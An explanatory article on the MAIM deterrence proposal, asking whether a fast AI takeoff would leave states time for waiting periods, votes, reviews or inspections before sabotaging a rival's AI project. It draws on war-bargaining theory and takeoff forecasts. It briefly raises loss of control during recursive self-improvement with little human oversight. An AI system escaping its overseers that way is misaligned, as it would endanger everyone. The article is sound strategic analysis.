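# Does a fast AI takeoff leave time to deliberate before sabotaging a rival?

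## What is the proposal to sabotage rival AI projects, and what would slow an attack down?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed system of deterrence between states. If a state bid for dominance through artificial intelligence, rivals would sabotage its AI project before it succeeded. The proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The paper drew a series of critical replies, and part of the debate since then has been about whether a state would have time to deliberate before attacking. Governments considering an attack on another state usually want to check their intelligence and their authority first, which can take weeks. Only some forecasts of AI progress leave enough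 time for these checks.

### Superintelligence and the route to it

Superintelligence is AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. It is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for systems that match people across a wide range of work.

Strategists worry most about a takeoff driven by AI research itself. Companies already use AI to help build AI, but people steer and review much of the work. In an intelligence recursion, many AI systems do the research without people and design the next generation, which then takes over the job. The generation time is how long a system needs to produce its improved successor. If generation times keep getting shorter, progress accelerates. Recursion can also happen without much acceleration, for instance if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the systems spend most of their time waiting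 for experiments to finish.

An intelligence explosion is an accelerating recursion, in which AI-driven research compresses years of advances into months or less. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked about doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, cites the remark as a sign that leading companies are planning for a recursion. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and it counts as fast if it lasts days to a few months.

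A recursion is easy to confuse with an explosion, but outsiders may be able to detect it sooner. A recursion is something a company does, so spies or inspectors could in principle observe it as it happens. An explosion is a rate of progress, which may become obvious only once it is well under way.

### The threat and the ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from a dilemma, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarizes. A state that builds superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, and it endangers everyone if it loses control. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case, without needing to work out beforehand which will happen.

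On the first branch, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could field new weapons faster than others could counter them, and might even undo its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Such a lead would be a decisive advantage, allowing one state to dominate the rest. Promises of good behaviour would not help much. Russia, in their example, would not be reassured by American promises of peaceful use. On the second branch, they point out that there would be little human oversight during a recursion, when AI systems have broad freedom to design their successors, and that even allies would have reason for alarm.

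The step from capability to power is the most doubtful part of this. Jacob Stokes, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would still have to apply the technology to valuable tasks, more cheaply than by other means, and that could sometimes prove unworkable. Stokes is writing about AGI, though, and a system far beyond human ability might do much of the work of turning capability into power itself. His argument also doesn't rule out the second branch, since he counts large-scale loss of control among the ways AGI could shift the balance of power.

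MAIM's answer to the dilemma is a threat to disable the project. The threat follows what strategists call an escalation ladder, an ordered set of hostile steps. The first step is espionage, which does no direct harm. The second is covert sabotage, which sets the project back while the attacker conceals its role. The third is overt sabotage, mainly through cyberattacks that the attacker wants the victim to notice. Physical strikes on data centres come next, and the last step is wider war.

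Hendrycks and Khoja see the ladder mainly as a means of communication. A state that climbs it step by step shows that it is increasingly uncomfortable and ready to go further, and the rival gets chances to stop. If the rival instead hardens its facilities and ignores demands for openness, the others have "ample confirmation" of its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to pair the ladder with stabilising measures: talks about red lines (stated thresholds whose crossing triggers a response), some mutual inspection of data centres, and, in the original paper, data centres sited far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. All of this takes time. A limited act of sabotage works as a message only if the rival has time to discover it, interpret it and change course, and the sender then has time to see whether the rival did.

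The more escalatory options have already entered public debate. In his August 2026 report for CNAS, Stokes advised Washington to run an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. At an online event the following week, he discussed options ranging from diplomacy and cyber operations to strikes on Chinese data centres, and he conceded that such options could drag the two countries into full-scale war. This account comes from the Taiwanese news portal 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), which also carried the reply of Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*. Hu wrote that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases in the region and the American mainland. Hu is a commentator and does not decide Chinese policy, but a planner in Washington could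 hardly rule out the retaliation he described.

Stokes disagrees with Hendrycks and Khoja about what should trigger sabotage. In defending MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja reject "AGI" as a threshold because it is too vague to shape what a rival expects. They propose recursion instead, and think disruption is clearly warranted if a huge fleet of AIs is engineering the next generation without human help. Stokes acknowledges that the arrival of AGI may be neither a discrete event nor an observable one. An exercise about stopping AGI would therefore have to begin by settling what the participants are looking for.

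### How the threat differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower dared to strike first because the other would strike back. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after the harm, MAIM threatens to prevent the harm by acting before it occurs. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a critical essay from AI Frontiers, draws this distinction, as do Hendrycks and Khoja in defending MAIM against its critics.

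Nuclear deterrence relies on dependable retaliation and a clear way to tell who attacked, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected that MAIM lacks both. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither, because a state that expects someone to wreck its project has reason to hold back even if it would never learn who did it.

Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation and his colleagues raised a second objection, which is harder to answer. They argued that the threat may not deter at all, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is still useful against such a state, since the state must spend resources on protection and has a reason to choose less alarming methods than recursion. That is a fair answer to the charge of uselessness, but in giving it they concede that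 some states might carry on regardless. A rival would then have to decide whether to carry out its threat.

Sabotage differs from nuclear retaliation in how long a government can wait before acting. A government with missile submarines at sea can wait out an ambiguous warning because it will still be able to retaliate later. (Land-based missiles are the exception. An enemy might destroy them in their silos, which is why nuclear planners worry about decisions made in minutes.) The opportunity to sabotage an AI project is temporary, because once the rival holds a decisive advantage, disabling its data centres may be impossible or may no longer matter. Sabotage under MAIM also rests on less certain evidence, since it responds to a forecast of what a research project will become rather than to an attack that has already happened.

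Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a way to avoid the deadline altogether. They also draw on the Cold War, but on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI sector more resilient and prepare counters to an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to restrict the pace of AI progress. A state that could absorb a rival's breakthrough would not need to rush an attack. It is unclear whether any state could withstand a true superintelligence, and Hendrycks and Khoja plainly doubt it.

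### Preventive or preemptive?

Lawyers and strategists distinguish two kinds of attack that come before the other side has struck. A preemptive attack forestalls an attack that the attacker believes is imminent, and the usual example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in 1967. A preventive attack forestalls a future shift in power, and the usual example is Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981.

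Writers on MAIM use "preventive" and "preemption" inconsistently. The March 2025 proposal uses the phrase "preventive sabotage". Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote of "preemption" and kept "preventive" for the outright war that a state with a weak AI programme might start in desperation. Yet the American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which they offer as a comparison, was preventive by the ordinary definitions, because it targeted a capability Iran might acquire. Sabotage of an AI project is mostly preventive in the same sense. It begins to count as preemption only if the attacker believes the rival is about to use its new power.

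The distinction between preemption and prevention matters because preemption has long been an excuse for acting in haste. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote in 1841 that a claim of anticipatory self-defence requires a necessity that leaves "no moment for deliberation", and lawyers still cite his formula. Prevention lacks this excuse because a shift in power normally takes years, which leaves time to think. Hendrycks and Khoja in effect claim the excuse for a preventive act when they say that states will see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. The strength of that claim depends on how soon a rival could get there.

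### Four brakes on an attack

A deliberative brake is a step that must come before an attack, takes time, and can stop the attack. A briefing for a leader who has already given the order is not a brake, however long it lasts, because it cannot stop the attack.

Nobody has worked out such procedures for attacks on AI projects. MAIM includes an escalation ladder and proposals for transparency, but no rules about who must check what before a state moves up a rung. The four brakes below come from nuclear command, constitutional law, intelligence work and arms control, and it is unclear how well they would work for AI. To illustrate each one, suppose an intelligence agency tells its government that a rival's largest data centre has begun a recursion.

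A **waiting period** is a fixed interval between that judgement and permission to act. It allows for the correction of mistakes that time alone can reveal, such as a faulty reading, a misunderstood message, or an overreaction from initial alarm. After a week, the suspected recursive self-improvement may turn out to be ordinary training for a new product.

A **vote** in a legislature or cabinet puts the decision before people who did not propose the attack. It guards against errors of judgement or motive, which can occur even when the facts are right. If a recursion has begun, a leader may still be wrong that it justifies the risk of war, or may want a confrontation for domestic reasons.

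In an **independent review**, a second team with no stake in the first team's conclusion examines the raw evidence to catch faulty inferences. For example, the agency might have seen heavy use of computing power, a halt in publications and a few unexplained staff moves, and inferred recursion because it already expected it. The second team might find that the same signs have several less alarming explanations.

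An **inspection demand** is a demand that the rival let outsiders inspect its project. Of the four ways to slow an attack, only this one can provide facts from inside the project that deliberation alone can't supply. A refusal can also be evidence, but it is ambiguous because companies guard trade secrets from everyone. The rival could also use the talks to stall.

All four are mainly useful for preventing false alarms, in which a state mistakes a harmless project for a decisive threat. They do much less to prevent missed warnings, in which a state fails to recognise a real threat in time, and every day they take makes a late response more likely. How much this delay matters depends on the length of the window between the first usable warning of a rival's takeoff and the moment when sabotage can no longer prevent a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months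 or years to produce superintelligence, while their critic David Abecassis thinks it could take days or weeks. On either view, a state that wants to attack only after due deliberation must be able to detect the threat, check it, decide and act within the window.

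## Why would a rival's approach to superintelligence look like a closing window?

A state that sees a rival nearing superintelligence has a reason to hurry even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack. The state expects a large, fast and lasting shift in power. It can't rely on the rival's promises to behave well afterwards, because by then nobody will be able to enforce them. It can still disrupt the project now but may have no way to do so once the shift is complete, so each day of delay leaves it less time to act.

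Delay is riskier for a state that doesn't know exactly when it will be too late to act. If a government knew its chance would expire on 1 June, it could deliberate until the end of May. With only a rough idea of the date, it takes a risk each day it waits, because that day might be the last on which sabotage would help.

Most people who have set out this argument meant it as a warning. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the beliefs that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence also imply that the race is extremely dangerous, partly because it makes a great-power war more likely. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay critical of MAIM, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed MAIM, recommends that states maintain a threat of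 sabotage in the hope of discouraging dangerous projects, but it doesn't recommend attacking in haste.

### A promise nobody could enforce

The argument comes from older work on war between states. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon examined why states sometimes fail to reach one. One reason he gave is a commitment problem, where one side can't be trusted to keep the settlement. A rising state may offer generous terms today, but once it is stronger it will want better ones, and no authority stands above states to hold it to the bargain. The declining state foresees this and may fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

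The declining state in Fearon's account fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it has no reason to fear an invasion. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it still would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained considerable leverage over the United States, which relied on oil.

The declining state can have a reason to attack even if it isn't mistaken about anything. In Fearon's model, both governments know exactly how strong each will become and what each wants, and they can still end up at war. This limits what reviews and inspections can achieve. They can correct a false belief that a rival is about to surge ahead, but if the belief is true, they will confirm it and the motive for attacking will be as strong as before.

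Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how large the shift must be. Two states divide a stream of benefits over many rounds. Either can start a war, which gives the winner the whole stream from then on but destroys a fraction *d* of it. The rising state would win with probability *p* today and *p* + Δ from the next round onwards. If the states care enough about the future, the declining state prefers to fight at once whenever

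Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

Suppose that war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, and that the rising state's chance of winning is about to climb from 30% to 80%. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8, or 56% of the original total. If it waits, the rising state can demand what it would expect to win by force, which is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, leaving the declining state with 36%. Even if the rising state offered to give up everything in the current round, that would not compensate the declining state for its smaller share in all the later rounds.

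The speed of the shift in power matters because a rising state can be made to give its rival concessions only while the rival is still strong enough to insist on them. Those concessions could be spread over decades if the shift took that long, but a takeoff lasting a few weeks would leave hardly any time for them.

In this formula, the shift needed to make attack rational also depends on how much war would destroy. The shift must exceed 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of the total, and no shift is large enough if war destroys half or more, because a probability can't rise by more than 100 points. A deniable cyberattack that did little damage might therefore seem worthwhile against a modest shift, while a strike that was likely to end in nuclear war would not. But this result assumes that war would be as destructive after the shift as before it. A state that expected superintelligence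 to let its rival win with little destruction would have a much stronger reason to act, because after the shift it could no longer use the prospect of a destructive war to bargain for a share.

Stephen Van Evera studied such situations as "windows", and Fearon credits him with an unusually full treatment of the commitment problem in preventive war. Van Evera distinguished a window of opportunity, a fading chance to attack, from a window of vulnerability, a growing exposure to attack. A state falling behind in AI could face both at once, since its rival's project would become harder to stop while the state's own defences became less useful.

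But Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the theory doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. In Powell's model the winner takes everything for good, so the problem disappears with the loser. Sabotaging a data centre would be far less final. The rival would keep its researchers and most of what they had learned, and it could rebuild. The attacker would then face the same problem again, with a rival that had a new grievance.

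### How the argument applies to AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that the mere pursuit of a decisive breakthrough could tempt rivals "to act before their window closes". It cites Cold War precedents, including American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme.

They describe two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that destroys a country's critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also undo the nuclear balance. AI might reveal the positions of missile submarines, find mobile launchers, or enable a missile defence that stops any retaliation. Only a strategic monopoly is clearly a fully decisive advantage. But Fearon's declining state fears a bad peace more than conquest, so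 subnuclear dominance could also be a motive for attack, especially if the state expected to lose little by attacking.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the shift to superintelligence to be fast because of recursion, in which AI does the research that improves AI. They imagine a single AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, and then 10,000 copies of it. Even if this sped up AI development only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. They think the first state to reach superintelligence might keep its lead for years, or indefinitely. They also think recursion could leave rivals behind even without an intelligence explosion. In that case, a rival would have much the same motive for sabotage but more time to deliberate.

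Hendrycks and colleagues also think states already have the means to attack. They argue that data centres above ground can't be defended against hypersonic missiles, and that building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The window could therefore also close if a rival finished a well-protected facility, or spread its computing across many sites, before it had made any breakthrough in AI. They note that other states could sabotage an underground project during construction, and they want governments to agree not to build such fortifications. Without an agreement, a state might feel pressed to attack a construction site long before anyone could tell whether the finished facility would produce a dangerous system.

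Making promises credible would be the most direct way to defeat the argument. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay that applies Fearon's paper to superintelligence, estimates a greater than 50% chance that a lone developer would gain a decisive advantage. It also argues that a rival's superintelligence isn't unacceptable in itself, because a guaranteed share of the resulting wealth would be far more attractive than a nuclear war. The essay suggests that such a guarantee could come from much better lie detection, which could show whether leaders intend to keep their treaties, or from an AI trained to refuse to help its own government disempower other countries.

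Neither idea gives a lasting guarantee, because sincere leaders can change their minds or lose office, and a government that owns an AI can retrain it. To be reassured, a rival would need to know that the AI's refusal was genuine and that nobody could remove it later. The essay describes commitment mechanisms as very difficult, and states can't count on having one ready for a crisis.

### Waiting, attacking, and fear of the other side's attack

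The argument so far assumes that the declining state knows what is coming. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, drops that assumption in his essay for AI Frontiers. He imagines a fearful state that has signs, but no proof, that its rival is about to make a breakthrough. It can wait for better information and risk finding out too late, or it can attack now and risk retaliation, which it may think less bad than permanent domination.

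The possibility of a fast takeoff distorts this choice even if a fast takeoff is unlikely, because a state that misses the warning could lose its independence. Both powers know that a fast takeoff could happen and that they might fail to detect it, and Arnold doubts that the monitoring available to them is good enough to establish in time whether one is happening. False alarms are also dangerous. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is racing ahead, when China is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. American sabotage then leads to retaliation and escalation.

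Arnold also describes a "preemptive spiral". Each side reasons that its rival will attack if the rival thinks that side is close to superintelligence, so it had better attack first. The pressure grows because each knows the other is reasoning the same way.

The spiral is less convincing than the dilemma. If China were preparing to sabotage an American project out of fear, sabotaging Chinese data centres first would leave China still afraid, with most of its hackers and all of its missiles. To protect its project by striking first, the United States would have to disable the forces that threatened it, which would require a much larger attack. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages cause many wars by themselves, even between armies. He notes that European leaders held extreme views about these advantages in July 1914 but didn't conclude that one side would always want to attack. He thinks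 such advantages are more likely to make other disputes harder to settle.

For AI, the most dangerous of those other disputes is probably the one over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. A government that already expected to fight over Taiwan might think that attacking data centres would add little to the danger.

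Arnold himself wants to fix MAIM. He calls for states to track more indicators of progress and agree on clear thresholds for action, so they would less often have to choose between waiting and attacking on poor evidence.

### Which beliefs raise the odds of an attack?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025), is the most systematic treatment of this question. It is about AGI, so applying its results to superintelligence requires care. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four main variables from a later version of the study in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025).

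The first factor is how much leaders expect AGI to shift the balance of power. They are most likely to attack if they believe it will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for getting there first. Clark explains that if AI instead spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to risk an attack.

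Even a leader who fears a rival's project has no reason to attack it if the attack would fail. Burdette and Demelash therefore recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that the development of AGI doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. Hendrycks and colleagues want nearly the reverse, because their system of deterrence works only if projects stay vulnerable. Hardening might well be safer than staying vulnerable once it is finished, but until then it gives a nervous rival the kind of deadline described above.

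The decision to attack also depends on what the attacker risks. For great powers, the main risk is escalation to general war. A leader who believes an attack will stay limited expects far less harm than one who expects nuclear retaliation, and neither can be sure in advance.

The last variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes both armed conflict and excessive demands from a stronger rival. A state that thinks it could live with its rival's victory has less reason to prevent it. Britain and France would presumably be less alarmed by an American breakthrough than China would, even if all three agreed about its military value.

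An attack becomes most likely when all four favour it. If leaders expect an irrevocable shift that will leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction, and think they can prevent it by force without a general war, "they might roll the iron dice", in the study's words. That is a demanding set of beliefs, and the later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes after analysing three scenarios that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

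Both versions also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. MAIM is mainly about prevention, where a state that is behind sabotages the leader. But a leader can face a closing window too, because its advantage will shrink as others catch up. The leader may also have better means of attack, and it will know from experience what its AI is worth, which a state that is behind has to guess.

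The effect of uncertainty is harder to predict. Another RAND paper, whose abstract an Argentine defence university republished as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, allows that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong. Uncertainty might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or how close the danger is. Arnold's dilemma illustrates the first effect, but a cautious leader could decide that the same incomplete evidence doesn't justify starting a war.

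In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that states are most likely to miscalculate during a long period when nobody knows who is ahead, and that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, disagrees in the same volume and treats speed as a danger in itself. Kreps is right that openness would prevent some false alarms. But in Fearon's model, states go to war even though they can clearly see the coming shift in power, so openness could also remove a doubt that had kept a government from acting.

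### Would the lead be decisive?

If no AI lead can overcome a nuclear deterrent, the window never fully closes. A state that has fallen behind could still threaten to destroy an invader, no matter how capable the invader's AI is.

Fearon defends this view in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He doesn't think AGI will make possible a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence against nuclear attack. Both are enormously complex, and no state could test its plan under real conditions before relying on it. The rival would also have many countermeasures, such as decoys, random movements, systems cut off from outside networks, and other ways of delivering a weapon. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more that AGI will help small groups acquire weapons of mass destruction.

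This argument is strong for any system that people can now imagine, because a planner who had to destroy every submarine on the first attempt would need extraordinary confidence in an untested plan. It is weaker as a forecast about superintelligence, which might find methods that nobody has thought to defend against. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. The comparison is a reason to doubt predictions either way, since it gives no evidence that such a method exists.

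Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether any state would get far enough ahead to try. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), they observe that progress had been fairly steady and that China was only about six months behind the United States. A state could also narrow the gap by stealing its rival's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Like Fearon, they think states could probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to keep a credible deterrent.

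A defender of MAIM replied in the comments beneath their essay that a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability if progress accelerates. At ten times the ordinary pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. The closing-window argument therefore depends heavily on takeoff speed. A state six months behind had little reason to panic at the pace of 2025, but the same delay might be too long in a rapid recursion.

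Even then, turning a weapon design into a weapon would take time. Rendall and colleagues report the sceptics' point that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. If a superintelligence needed a year to turn its discoveries into working missile defences, the rival would also have that year to deliberate, provided sabotage could still stop the work. It might not if copies of the system were already running in many places.

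Leaders' beliefs about decisive advantage may matter more in a crisis than the truth. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that fear of a disarming strike could lead to a preventive attack even if such a strike is technically infeasible. If Fearon is right, governments would do well to establish that early and convince one another of it, because an argument about decoys and submarines is unlikely to calm a leader who first hears it during an emergency.

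### Would leaders act?

A government would feel pressure to hurry only if it recognised the danger, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments will do so reliably. Leaders would need to be sure enough that superintelligence brings domination to risk a war over it. They would also have to overcome a strong bias towards the status quo, in which training an AI system is normal business and a missile strike on a data centre is an outrage.

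The threat of retaliation would further deter Chinese leaders. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination, which is uncertain, than a nuclear war. The attack might also fail, since the United States could rebuild its data centres or move the training elsewhere.

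Chinese leaders may not see a closing window. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects China to follow American AI projects closely and competently. But it adds that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem sceptical that today's language models will scale up to superintelligence. Good intelligence about an American project would not alarm an official who expected the project to fall short of superintelligence.

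Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, share many of these doubts. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. It is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. Their paper also quotes President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is some evidence against complacency. But a leader can believe that slogan without believing that the race will end in a decisive advantage or that losing it would justify a war.

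Rendall and colleagues don't rule out an attack. They note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if it were clear that the rival's leading AIs were undergoing an intelligence explosion. Such evidence would overcome much of the disbelief that now restrains governments. But it might arrive after part of the window had closed, and a government that had never taken the danger seriously would then have to decide what to do.

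## How fast could an intelligence explosion run?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one that happens over "minutes, hours, or days". In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described self-improvement that reaches superintelligence in "weeks or less". Luuk (2026) quotes and disputes both passages in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. If takeoff is as fast as Bostrom's definition, a rival government will have almost no time to deliberate before sabotaging the project.

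David Abecassis raises a similar worry about MAIM in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He writes that some people find it plausible that a recursion would run too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja describe this as a claim about days to weeks, but his essay gives no figure. Part of his objection would hold even if a takeoff lasted months, because a state that waits for a recursion before reacting has waited about as long as it can and has little room for error.

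Hendrycks and Khoja expect an intelligence explosion to take months to years, which they think would leave rivals "plenty of time to disrupt". They base that timeline on "most projections", which they don't name. They also warn that a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage "only shortly after" it starts machine-speed research. These claims are hard to reconcile unless "shortly" means many months.

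### Do the projections say months to years?

The most detailed projection is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The model simulates how long it would take to get from an automated coder to superintelligence. An automated coder is an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms the best humans by twice as much as they outperform the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

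Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, gives a 30% chance that this passage takes less than a year and a 60% chance that it takes less than three. The simulations alone gave 26% and 43%. He raised both numbers mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, he put his median at two years and allowed about a one-in-five chance of ten years or more. (His median dates for the two milestones are further apart, at 2032 and 2036. Both forecasts have long tails, and the difference between two medians isn't the median of the difference.)

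On these numbers, Hendrycks and Khoja are right about the central estimate. But Lifland counts from when AI takes over the coding, which is before a recursion starts. People still decide which experiments to run and what to learn from them, a skill the modellers call research taste. The work can go on without people only once AI matches the best human researchers at this. From that point to superintelligence, the simulations range from a takeoff lasting months to a fizzle, in which progress has to wait for more chips. A state whose red line is the recursion itself would therefore typically have less than Lifland's two years, and in a bad case only months, which a government that thinks its survival is at stake has to plan for too.

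The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives very fast takeoffs a lower probability than before. The earlier model assumed that software improvements take effect at once. The new one simulates the training run, because a company has to train a model before it can benefit from many of those improvements. Brendan Halstead, one of the three forecasters, suspects that AI research has other slow steps that nobody has modelled, so he gives a quarter of his simulated takeoffs a minimum length of six months. He counts a takeoff as finished when AI matches top experts at nearly everything, which comes before superintelligence. He also caps many of his takeoffs at two, five or ten years, because automated chip production should shorten the slowest ones. Lifland slightly raised his estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste, which makes his simulated takeoffs faster. All these forecasts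 assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, offer less support for the claim about months to years. They argue that AI could set off a runaway loop of improvement without additional chips. Training a system from scratch takes months, and many experiments need a lot of computing power, but they find possible workarounds for both obstacles. They don't establish how long an explosion would take. If the workarounds were good enough, the loop might run faster than today's training runs suggest.

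None of these forecasts rests on much data. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, points out that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and that changing one of them can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter governs when the takeoff starts. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, wrote in the 2025 post that he trusted the model even less on takeoff speed than on dates. He thought disputes about how to model a takeoff mattered more, at that stage, than evidence about any one number.

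Hendrycks and Khoja can fairly claim that the best-known quantitative forecast centres on years, with a substantial chance of months. Nothing in it suggests days, but it depends heavily on how its makers think the feedback loop works.

### The feedback loop and its frictions

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) gives a fuller account of the loop. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and many universities contributed to it, including the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The paper concentrates on software because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

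Better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce because they can do more of the work and do it faster, and the larger workforce then produces better AI systems. Older technologies had similar feedback loops (better chips run better chip-design tools), but people still did most of the work of producing the next generation. As AI takes over that work, each improvement speeds up a larger share of the process.

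Chan and colleagues estimate how large the AI workforce could be from OpenAI's computing capacity, which can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one day's work for a human researcher. At that rate, OpenAI's capacity could do the work of 20 million researchers. A tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people whom leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's. They also don't estimate whether 20 million researchers would find enough useful things to do.

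Diminishing returns might slow an intelligence explosion. In fields from computer hardware to agriculture, researchers find the easy ideas first, so keeping up the same rate of progress takes more and more researchers. Extra researchers also duplicate one another's work, and some problems are hard to split among many people working at once.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. The limited data suggest that a purely software-driven explosion can't happen if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms alone wouldn't remove this constraint, because they would make experiments and training runs more efficient by the same proportion. The constraint would weaken if small experiments could reliably predict what works at large scale. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, but it isn't clear how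 much progress that will allow.

Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues expect that, after 2028, new text will appear on the internet too slowly to sustain today's pace, let alone a faster one. In mathematics and programming, companies get around this by letting models generate attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This method also suits AI research fairly well, since a system can change some code, run it and see whether the result improved. In biology, feedback requires slower and more expensive laboratory work.

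Tasks that AI can't do could hold up everything else. Suppose AI does 90% of the research instantly, and people must still do the remaining 10%. If progress needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, research speeds up only tenfold. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks. But they have no data on which tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks will matter.

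Some steps take a long time no matter who does them. Training a leading model, for example, can take three months or more. But companies can improve an existing model repeatedly after its main training, and more efficient methods let a system reach a given level with less training. Nobody has shown how much time these workarounds could save.

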